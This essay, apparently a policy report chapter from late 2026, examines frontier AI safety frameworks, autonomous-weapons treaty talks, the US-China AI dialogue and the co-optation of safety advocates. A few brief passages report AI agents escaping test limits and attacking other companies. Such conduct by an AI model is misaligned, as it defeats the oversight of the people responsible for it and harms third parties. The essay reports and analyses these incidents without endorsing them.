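Twelve companies published frameworks, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had done so before they signed the Seoul commitments, so the commitments don't explain all twelve. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the documents on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so companies could have improved considerably without new ideas.

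Companies most often fell short on the main promise. They generally did not state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or say what abilities would make them pause development. Unless a company states such limits, nobody can show that it has exceeded them. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, and AI companies lack the decades of accident data that risk managers in aviation have. But a company does not need to know the exact probability of a disaster to name an ability that would make it pause.

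In its AI Safety Index of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked beyond the documents. No company received a grade above C+ overall, or above D for its plans to control extremely capable AI. The institute was not neutral, since it had organised the 2023 letter that asked for a pause, but the independent experts on its panel set the grades.

California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice have since made the promise to publish a framework more binding, but companies still choose their own thresholds.

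### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had gone further than most companies. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it pledged to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' abilities. It removed that pledge in a new version in February 2026. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

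Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also observed that governments had been slow to act and now cared more about competitiveness. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models.

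The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when it also had competitors. Since then, the promise had become harder to keep. A pause clause is easy to keep while a company's models are far from the threshold for pausing, and becomes hard to keep at about the time it would start to matter. Someone who relied on the pledge could fairly feel misled. But Anthropic announced and explained the change, which is better than keeping the wording and quietly lowering its standard for adequate safety.

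The revision is also in tension with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic had promised not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its threshold. Nobody was responsible for deciding whether the new policy was compatible with that promise. Advocates of binding rules can use the company's own reasoning, because a law that applied to every developer would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of stopping. Dario Amodei's call in September for the industry to pace itself follows the same logic. A law in one country would still leave its developers competing with foreign rivals.

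### Landmines and the decision to leave

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a United Nations treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus. In 1995 and 1996 they met to revise its rules on landmines, while the International Campaign to Ban Landmines pressed for a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. The members agreed only to restrictions, such as a requirement that the mines be detectable.

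Governments that favoured a landmine ban met in Ottawa in October 1996. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting everyone to come back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that did not yet exist. They negotiated it in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea, failed to get it and withdrew. That December, 122 states signed the treaty.

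Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in them has nearly ended. The treaty also influenced some countries that never joined. The United States, for example, hardly used anti-personnel mines for many years. The campaign's main demand, a complete ban, therefore reached Schumaker's output level in most of the world. It also had an impact for some time. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover explosives fell to about 3,500 in 2013.

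Landmine casualties rose above 6,000 in 2024. Russia, which never signed the Mine Ban Treaty, has laid mines across much of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, have left the treaty because they want mines for defence. The ban held up well in peacetime without the largest military powers, but much less well among members that felt threatened by one of them.

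### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013. It wants a treaty that keeps humans in control of the use of force, a cause AI researchers supported from early on. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) soon took up the issue. They held expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then decided to set up a formal group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

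Progress then slowed. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that the 2021 review conference sent the subject back to the experts because Russia, the United States and others resisted. The campaign called the forum a dead end and suggested that willing states make their own agreement first, as they had over landmines, but it kept working in Geneva. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a treaty by 2026. The CCW responded with a mandate for its experts to work by consensus until 2026 on elements of an instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) described this mandate as the lowest common denominator.

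The experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), thought the report understated the progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in New York for a resolution that, according to the Red Cross, called for negotiations.

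The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran through the night. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes the two main proposals before it, which can be compared with the result:

| | Task | Time | Required product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico | Negotiate | 25 days in 2027 | Draft protocol in 2027 |
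| Committee chair, from Peru | Negotiate | 15 days a year in 2027 and 2028 | Draft protocol by 2028 |
| Agreed mandate | "Elaborate" | Two years | An instrument that may not be binding |

At UN talks on "killer robots", some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", the conference's president told reporters (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Russia led the opposition and delayed proceedings from the first day, while the United States sought a compromise but resisted a binding treaty (Antena 3, *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian). The same article says that European and NATO states were open to a new protocol, but lists Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. It is therefore hard to tell how many governments were content to let Russia object for them.

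Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome of the talks on autonomous weapons a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The mandate is a small advance because it now requires the experts to produce an instrument, rather than elements of one, and to recommend whether it should be binding. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute saw the outcome as a 14th year of talking about weapons already in use (WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

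### Access without decision

Campaigners have plenty of access to talks run by consensus, where they can attend sessions, brief diplomats and count their supporters. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 states were in support halfway through the November conference. But the CCW has 128 members, and under consensus a single objector can block a rule that the other 127 support. Extra supporters therefore help the campaign little unless they can change the objector's mind.

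The consensus rule also makes it easy for governments that do not want a treaty to delay one. They can look cooperative by agreeing to further talks without giving anything up, and the next mandate again needs everyone's consent. A diplomat who does want a treaty will usually accept a weak mandate because the alternative is no mandate. EVZ's *„Roboții ucigași” sunt la orizont* reports that in 2021 Switzerland, speaking for a group of countries, complained that some states were abusing the consensus rule to block the process.

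Consensus can still produce rules. In 1995 the CCW banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had used them widely, and Russia, China and the United States eventually joined. But those lasers had limited military value, much less than the autonomous drones that Russia and Ukraine are developing in the middle of a war. Antena 3 reports that the CCW has adopted no new law on weapons for 30 years, which is roughly right apart from a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions.

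The campaign could leave the current talks, as states that wanted to ban cluster munitions did before signing their own treaty in 2008. The United States stayed out of that treaty, but Textron, the last American company making cluster bombs, stopped production in 2016. The 163 states that voted in October could also open negotiations through the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. A majority there produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

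Leaving the Geneva talks for a separate treaty would have more drawbacks now than it did in 1996. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but they can't tell from the outside of a drone whether a person or a program will choose the target, and a software update could change that overnight. Members would struggle to prove they were complying, and those that border Russia might be the first to withdraw. A treaty among willing states could still define human control and make it harder for the main developers to sell to members. The campaign has to weigh that against two more years in Geneva, where the major powers attend but can block any binding text.

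Leaving out the largest powers would be a bigger problem for advocates of an international agreement on frontier AI than it was for advocates of a landmine ban. Dozens of countries made landmines, but nearly all the most capable AI models come from companies in the United States and China, so a treaty without those two governments would cover very few developers.

### The US–China dialogue

Presidents Biden and Xi discussed AI several times. Their officials met in Geneva in 2024 to talk about its risks, and later that year the two leaders agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI came up again at Trump's summit with Xi in September 2026, when the two countries announced what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, due to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The governments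 also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

Describing the plan on 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to avoid misunderstandings between the two countries. Two old demands of AI safety advocates, testing and incident reporting, had won a place on the agenda for the heads of state of the world's two leading AI powers.

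EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week after Bessent's speech, officials had not said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. The 1963 nuclear hotline was also modest, but Washington and Moscow specified the equipment and locations at each end. Without a definition of a serious incident, it isn't clear whether the July break-in at Hugging Face would have qualified, since both companies are based in the United States.

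Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both thought minimal safeguards were good, but that they had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This covers far more than the nuclear understanding of 2024. But the agreement appeared in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to switching on the system.

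That same week, American diplomats at the autonomous weapons talks in Geneva mentioned Trump and Xi's discussion of human control, but their government still would not accept a binding treaty on the subject. The two leaders are expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

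## What happens to advocates who enter official processes?

Advocates who take government posts, money or committee seats may lose the freedom to criticise, but they may also change the institution they join. The sociologist Philip Selznick found both effects in one American agency in the 1940s. AI safety advocates have helped to build testing institutes, advised legislators and supplied some of the vocabulary that officials use. The American and British governments have still refused most of their demands for binding rules, and it is hard to say whether the advocates' involvement made refusing easier. Some critics think the advocates have captured policy and pushed aside harms that AI already causes. The advocates themselves disagree about whether to keep advising officials or to build a public movement that officials would fear.

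### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Congress set up the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams and bring electricity to a poor part of the South. Southern farm organisations distrusted large federal projects, partly because they wanted to protect racial segregation. According to *Participatory Spaces Under Urban Capitalism* (Holdo, 2024), the government presented the TVA as grassroots democracy and gave these organisations a part in planning it. People who might have led the resistance came to see the project as their own.

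Selznick's 1949 book on the Tennessee Valley Authority distinguished two kinds of co-optation. In formal co-optation, an agency that lacks public trust openly gives outsiders a place in its organisation. The outsiders share, in his words, "the responsibility for power rather than power itself". In informal co-optation, the agency gives real power, usually quietly, to a group that could otherwise obstruct its work.

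The TVA mostly co-opted local farmers' associations formally. It co-opted the state agricultural colleges and their allies in the American Farm Bureau Federation informally, by letting the colleges run its farm programme. They changed the agency. It left Black colleges out of the programme, gave up much of the public land it had meant to keep around its reservoirs, and sided with the colleges and their allies against other federal agencies that helped poorer farmers. *New Organizational Leadership*, an article on global economic governance, draws the general lesson that co-optation can shift leadership from one organisation to another. But the colleges may not deserve all the blame. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the TVA's history, puts more weight on the political conflicts of the New Deal.

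Informal co-optation may be the more important kind for AI, though Holdo excludes it from his definition because the group does gain something. Encyclopedia.com's entry on *co-optation* says organisations bring in outsiders for their elite status, their specialist knowledge or their ability to threaten the organisation's goals. AI safety researchers mostly have the first two. Frontier AI companies also have the third, because they can withhold their models from a testing institute that has no power to demand them. If Selznick's account applies here, such an institute is more likely to adapt to the companies than to the campaigners who wanted it.

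### Community mediation and the courts

Co-optation can also happen gradually. *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (Coy and Hedeen, 2005) describes how it happened to the American community mediation movement, which began in the late 1970s. The movement's founders thought the courts were slow, expensive and unresponsive to local needs. They wanted volunteers to help neighbours settle disputes, and hoped communities would gain more control over how they handled conflict. Over the next 25 years, the movement became part of the court system to varying degrees. Coy and Hedeen divide this process into four stages and expect their model to be at least partly useful for other movements.

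Much of the change came from ordinary practical decisions. Mediation centres needed cases, and crowded courts had plenty to send them. Referrals helped the centres get public money, which came with conditions. A judge could easily count the cases a centre had taken from the court, but could not easily tell whether a neighbourhood had become better at settling its own quarrels. Many courts then started their own mediation programmes, and some ordered people to attend or set qualifications that excluded experienced volunteers. Community Boards, a San Francisco programme, tried to avoid this by staying independent of the courts, but it handled relatively few cases.

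The mediators got much of what they wanted, because far more people could now settle a dispute without a trial. They lost most on the aims that courts had no use for. An AI testing institute could develop similarly. Its officials can count the models they have tested, and ministers can quote that number, but nobody keeps a record of the releases that companies should have delayed.

### Why a government might want independent partners

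Holdo argues that a government has something to lose by co-opting its challengers, because a group that people see as controlled by the government can't make it look trustworthy. In Holdo's view, social movement scholars overlook this when they assume, as they often do, that a government will co-opt its challengers if it can. They reason that suppressing a movement may cause more protest and giving in may look weak.

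He gives the example of Tamarod, an Egyptian youth movement that protested against President Mohamed Morsi and then supported the military coup that removed him in 2013. Its support helped General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi present himself as a champion of the earlier uprising. Al-Sisi then banned another youth movement and imprisoned its leaders. Tamarod, which by then had no credibility left as a democratic force, publicly approved.

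The alternative is what Holdo calls conditional cooperation, in which a group works with the government but visibly keeps the ability to refuse. He thinks rulers should prefer it when they share some of the movement's goals and need its help to achieve them, or when people trust the government so little that it can't carry out its plans without a credible partner.

Lyndon Johnson and Martin Luther King illustrate the first. Johnson wanted a voting rights law but lacked the votes in Congress, and he stood to gain from Black voters in the South. King pointed out that the only Southern states Johnson had lost in 1964 were the five where fewer than 40 per cent of Black residents had registered. King also went ahead with street protests in Selma that he knew Johnson would not welcome. The protests helped create the pressure Johnson needed, and King remained free to oppose him later over the Vietnam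 War.

Holdo's second example is Rosario in Argentina, where the city government let residents propose how to spend part of its budget after the financial crisis of 2001. His earlier article on the city, *Reasons of Power*, gives three conditions that made co-opting the participants a bad idea:

- The government faced a crisis of legitimacy, so it had a reason to try a new way of dealing with citizens.
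- Officials who helped to create the process came to care about its values.
- The process could make the government look legitimate only if people saw it as independent.

Holdo also observes that Gamson classed only five of his 53 groups as co-opted, meaning that they were recognised but made no substantial gains. Another 20, or four out of five recognised groups, won most of what they asked for. This is encouraging for advocates considering a seat on a committee, but some opponents may have recognised a group only after it had won.

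Holdo chose the two cases to illustrate his argument, so they don't show how common conditional cooperation is, and he acknowledges that budgeting schemes like Rosario's often lead to co-optation. King could also organize mass protests without Johnson's permission. Few AI safety researchers have comparable leverage, so a government may find it easier to keep their names attached to its work while ignoring their advice. Their best protection is probably that a testing institute won't reassure people who think it works for the companies or the minister.

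### Researchers and fellows in government

Many of the people who built the testing institutes had worked on AI safety elsewhere. Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of the British institute. Paul Christiano, who had run a team at OpenAI that tried to make language models follow human intentions, became head of AI safety at the American one in 2024. They brought skills that civil servants lacked, so they could start testing models much sooner.

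Advocates who took official jobs also had to accept the limits of those jobs. Ian Hogarth had warned about the race towards superhuman AI, but the institute that grew out of his taskforce describes itself as "not a regulator" and can't make anyone slow down. Hogarth may have kept his views but thought that a government needed to understand the models before it could restrain them. People who lead official bodies also usually can't campaign against government policy. The atomic scientists who became advisers accepted similar limits, and they also risked losing their security clearance.

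Other advocates work for legislators. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Its early funding came largely from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has also paid for much of the research on AI safety. Critics see this as a way for one wealthy donor to spread its worldview in the offices that write bills. Horizon replies that it doesn't direct its fellows' work. Technology companies have also paid for AI specialists in Congress, through a fellowship run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. A legislator who refused both kinds of help might therefore have nobody who could explain how a model works.

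The influence of a fellow in a senator's office is hard to measure. A fellow who drafts a clause on incident reporting may have changed a law, or may only have written down what the senator already wanted. Comparing the office's bills from before and after the fellow arrived would help, as would checking which clauses stayed in after companies objected.

People also leave government for AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Later that year Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the British one, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, though he said he would give the money to charity. Neither move shows that they favoured the companies while in office. But officials who expect to work in the industry have a reason to avoid antagonising companies, even if no company offers them anything. Longer waiting periods before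 officials can take industry jobs would reduce this worry, but would make the government jobs harder to fill.

### Organisations that need access and money

An organisation can become dependent on the companies it evaluates without any of its staff joining the government. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. It says it takes no payment from companies for its evaluations, which removes one source of pressure, but a company could still refuse it access after a critical report. The British institute is in much the same position. An evaluator may therefore soften a report slightly to keep its access, and may have good reason to think that testing models again the next year is worth it.

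Government money can have similar effects. In 1964 the United States began funding local community action groups as part of President Johnson's War on Poverty. Some of the groups used the money to organise poor residents against city officials. Congress kept the programme but gave local governments more control over the groups and shifted money from organising to services. Johnson's cooperation with King did not guarantee that his government would treat less powerful groups the same way.

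Private funding can cause a different problem. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Anton Leicht reports that senior Trump administration officials watch where AI safety money comes from and dismiss advice they can trace to the main donors. An organisation that is independent of the government and the companies may therefore still have little influence because it depends on one foundation. Having several unrelated funders would make it harder to dismiss and harder for any one funder to control.

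### "Safety", "security" and the engineers' objection

Governments have adopted the advocates' vocabulary more readily than their demands. Officials now speak of "frontier" models, "red-teaming" and "loss of control". In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that several of these terms have lost the meaning that engineers gave them. They call this change "safety revisionism" and blame both AI companies and AI safety organisations for it.

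Their main complaint is about who decides how much danger is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power, thought that technical experts should estimate the risks and that a democratic society should decide which to accept. He suggested that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers can use such a limit to work out how reliable each protective system has to be. At the strictest of the four levels in common use, a system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

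A "safety case" comes at the end of this process. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to set targets, when a safety case should show that a system meets a target somebody else has set. They make a similar complaint about "red-teaming". In computer security, the term means a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to intruders, but AI companies use it for probing a model until it produces something harmful.

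The difference matters when armies buy AI. A model that does well on general tests might still be unfit to help select targets. Safety depends on use, which is why nobody certifies a vehicle as safe without knowing whether it is a car or an aeroplane. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that military buyers will hear a familiar term and assume the usual checks have been done. They also think the confusion harms public debate. In his Paris speech, Vice President Vance contrasted "hand-wringing about safety" with building reliable power plants, although safety engineering does much to make power plants reliable.

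This is a strong criticism of the companies' frameworks, but it is less fair to many advocates. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September 2026 wanted the government to set binding standards, which is close to what Starr recommended. Khlaaf and Myers West also called fears of autonomous AI speculative, a view that has become harder to defend since agents broke out of tests and attacked other companies. Engineers' methods also can't answer every question about a general-purpose model. If officials want to know whether a model could help a stranger build a weapon, they can't limit the test to one intended use.

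In an earlier essay, *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, written after the Paris summit, Leicht warned advocates against rebranding like the change from "safety" to "security". He expected politicians to notice when the same people came back with the same proposals under a new name, and he thought a new name would work only if the agenda also changed. In Britain the agenda did change, because ministers took bias out of the institute's remit when they renamed it.

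### The opposite complaint

Some critics think that AI safety advocates captured government rather than being captured by it. Leicht, who is sympathetic to the advocates' aims, attributes both the British institute and the Bletchley summit to Sunak's repeated meetings with prominent advocates. If oil executives had obtained a government agency and an international summit that way, many people would have called it capture. The critics can also point out that the British institute and the EU's code of practice now give discrimination lower priority. Officials have limited time, and a team that spends a month testing whether a model can help with a virus can't spend that month examining welfare software that wrongly stops people's payments.

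The advocates do not seem to have captured the British government, since they did not get the law they wanted, and in Washington they could not prevent Trump from cancelling Biden's order. The politicians who dropped bias as a concern also had their own reasons. The Trump administration was hostile to work on discrimination and, at first, to most talk of safety, so campaigners on bias and on safety often had the same opponent. They have also worked together, as they did on the September letter to the Senate.

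Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks from AI made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The results, published in 2025, are evidence against the idea that one fear crowds out the other among the public. They are much weaker evidence about ministries, which have to leave something out of a budget or list of priorities.

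Capture, in the sense that Wei and his colleagues use for companies, also requires a policy that goes against the public interest, and testing models for weapons risks probably isn't such a policy. The complaint about displacement is more convincing, because displacement requires only a finite budget and a minister who puts security ahead of work on discrimination. It could happen without the advocates wanting it, but most of them accepted it without much protest.

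### Expert advice or public pressure

Leicht's account of 2023 helps explain why the advocates began with experts. Politicians had just realized that AI mattered and knew they didn't understand it, so they welcomed anyone who could explain it, and the people who did also warned them about it. By 2025, politicians thought they understood AI. They could also find out within minutes whether an expert had supported or opposed California's SB 1047, which made it harder for that expert to appear neutral.

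In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, advises advocates to make better arguments to officials and the public, look for proposals that also serve other goals, and prepare plans for when interest returns. Her examples of shared goals include vaccine development, preparation for cyberattacks, and government teams that track what AI can do. She insists that the overlap must be genuine, because advocates who disguise a safety rule as something else will lose officials' trust.

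The FRONTIER Act supports her advice to prepare, since its sponsors had a draft ready before the break-in at Hugging Face became public. Looking for shared goals has a drawback, which the mediation centres also discovered. Officials adopt the parts of a programme they find useful, and an advocate who proposes only those parts may never ask for the rest.

PauseAI organises volunteers to protest and contact their representatives because it thinks advice is not enough and politicians won't restrain a powerful industry unless voters make them. In 2025 it protested outside Google DeepMind's London office and organised a letter, signed by 60 British parliamentarians, which accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without timely safety information. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The campaign won parliamentarians' support from outside Parliament,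 and it used a voluntary commitment much as activists had used the Helsinki accords.

Leicht argued against building a mass movement in September 2025, about two weeks before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He made four main objections:

- Useful policies change quickly as the technology does. A movement built around stopping at GPT-4's level would now have a demand that nobody could carry out.
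- Supporters can't see the risk of extinction fall, so they have no way of knowing whether a change of demand is progress or betrayal.
- Most people who join will care more about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and may take over the movement.
- Opponents will use donor funding and the wilder protests to discredit both ordinary worried voters and the moderate policy institutes.

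He said the moratorium on state AI laws was defeated because senators believed the opposition was genuine. He would rather see small groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, which began with young people and has worked on the problem of AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

The Townsend Plan's experience suggests that his objection about changing policies is a good one. His objection about invisible progress has weakened, because supporters can count incidents in which agents escape their limits, if companies report them honestly. The danger of takeover may also be smaller than he feared, because a worker who fears for her job and a scientist who fears extinction could both support independent testing. They would disagree if a government offered generous payments to displaced workers but no testing.

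Some of Leicht's other advice has held up less well. In the earlier essay he told advocates to avoid "politically poisoned" wins, including broad state laws and another fight like SB 1047, because these would tie them more closely to the Democrats for little benefit. California, New York and Illinois have since passed the only binding American laws on frontier AI. He also doubted that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026, yet most sponsors of the strongest bills in Congress are Democrats. He could still be right about the long-term harm if a Republican Congress overrides those state laws because of who passed them.

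Several established organisations have moved towards pressuring government from outside anyway. The Center for AI Safety now has a public campaign called Team Human. The name could cover lost jobs and children's safety as easily as extinction, so the campaign will test whether an organisation can attract people with different worries and still direct them towards its own concerns.

Advocates have also begun spending on elections. Public First, a political group led by the former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. It was formed partly in response to the much richer fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman. The money gives advocates a way to reward allies and punish opponents that they lacked in 2023.

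Advocates can spend heavily on elections without having many voters behind them. Anthropic gave Public First's advocacy arm $20 million in February 2026, so part of the pressure on politicians to regulate frontier AI companies comes from one of those companies. Anthropic may sincerely want the rules, and its support might persuade a nervous legislator that the industry could accept them. But a candidate who relied on the money might hesitate to support a rule that Anthropic opposed. Membership fees and small donations would give the campaigners more freedom but would take years to build up.

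Advocates who advise governments and those who protest from outside can help each other, as they did in the campaign for a treaty on CFCs. The advisers can point to public anger they did not create, and they look reasonable beside the protesters. Leicht accepts that radical groups can help moderate ones, provided people can tell the two apart. That is difficult when the same few donors fund both and people may move from a protest group to a policy institute to a ministry within a couple of years.

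### Telling influence from absorption

An advocate's job title is poor evidence of either. A researcher would need to know what the advocate wanted before taking the post, what the government planned to do at that time, and what happened to both afterwards. The most useful kinds of evidence are these:

| Evidence | Suggests influence | Suggests co-optation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
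| Positions before and after entry | The government moves towards the advocate's old position | The advocate drops the demand and the government stays put | The advocate learned something new, or can't speak freely |
| Drafts and budgets | A clause or a budget line appears after the advocate proposes it | Officials quote the advocate but change nothing | Someone else proposed the same thing |
| Resignations | A threat to leave wins a concession | Nobody leaves when the government breaks its promise | Staff think their replacements would be worse |
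| Public dissent | Insiders criticise the government and keep their access | Critics fall silent or lose their posts | Insiders win the argument in private |

Some of the AI record already fits such a table. Thomas Metzinger's public dissent from the EU's expert group showed that he had kept his independence, but it didn't restore the red lines. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. His refusal to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which he expected to cost him most of his family's wealth, is good evidence that he was sincere. After he and others spoke out, OpenAI said it would not enforce such agreements, so his resignation had some effect, though not on how the company trained its models.

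The letter that the British institute's directors sent to Andy Burnham in November 2026 is more ambiguous. Co-opted officials would have had reason to avoid such a plain warning, but Burnham used it to support his own plans, so he may have welcomed it. The directors would show their independence more clearly if they publicly called voluntary access inadequate while ministers were defending it. The American centre's silence is more worrying, because the centre stopped publishing research that outsiders had been able to check.

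An adviser's public silence is the hardest evidence to interpret, because the adviser may have given up or may be winning an argument that would be lost if it became public. Governments could make it easier to tell which by publishing advisers' recommendations after a fixed delay, along with the reasons for any rejections. Advocates could help by writing down, before they accept a post, what they hope to change and what would make them leave.
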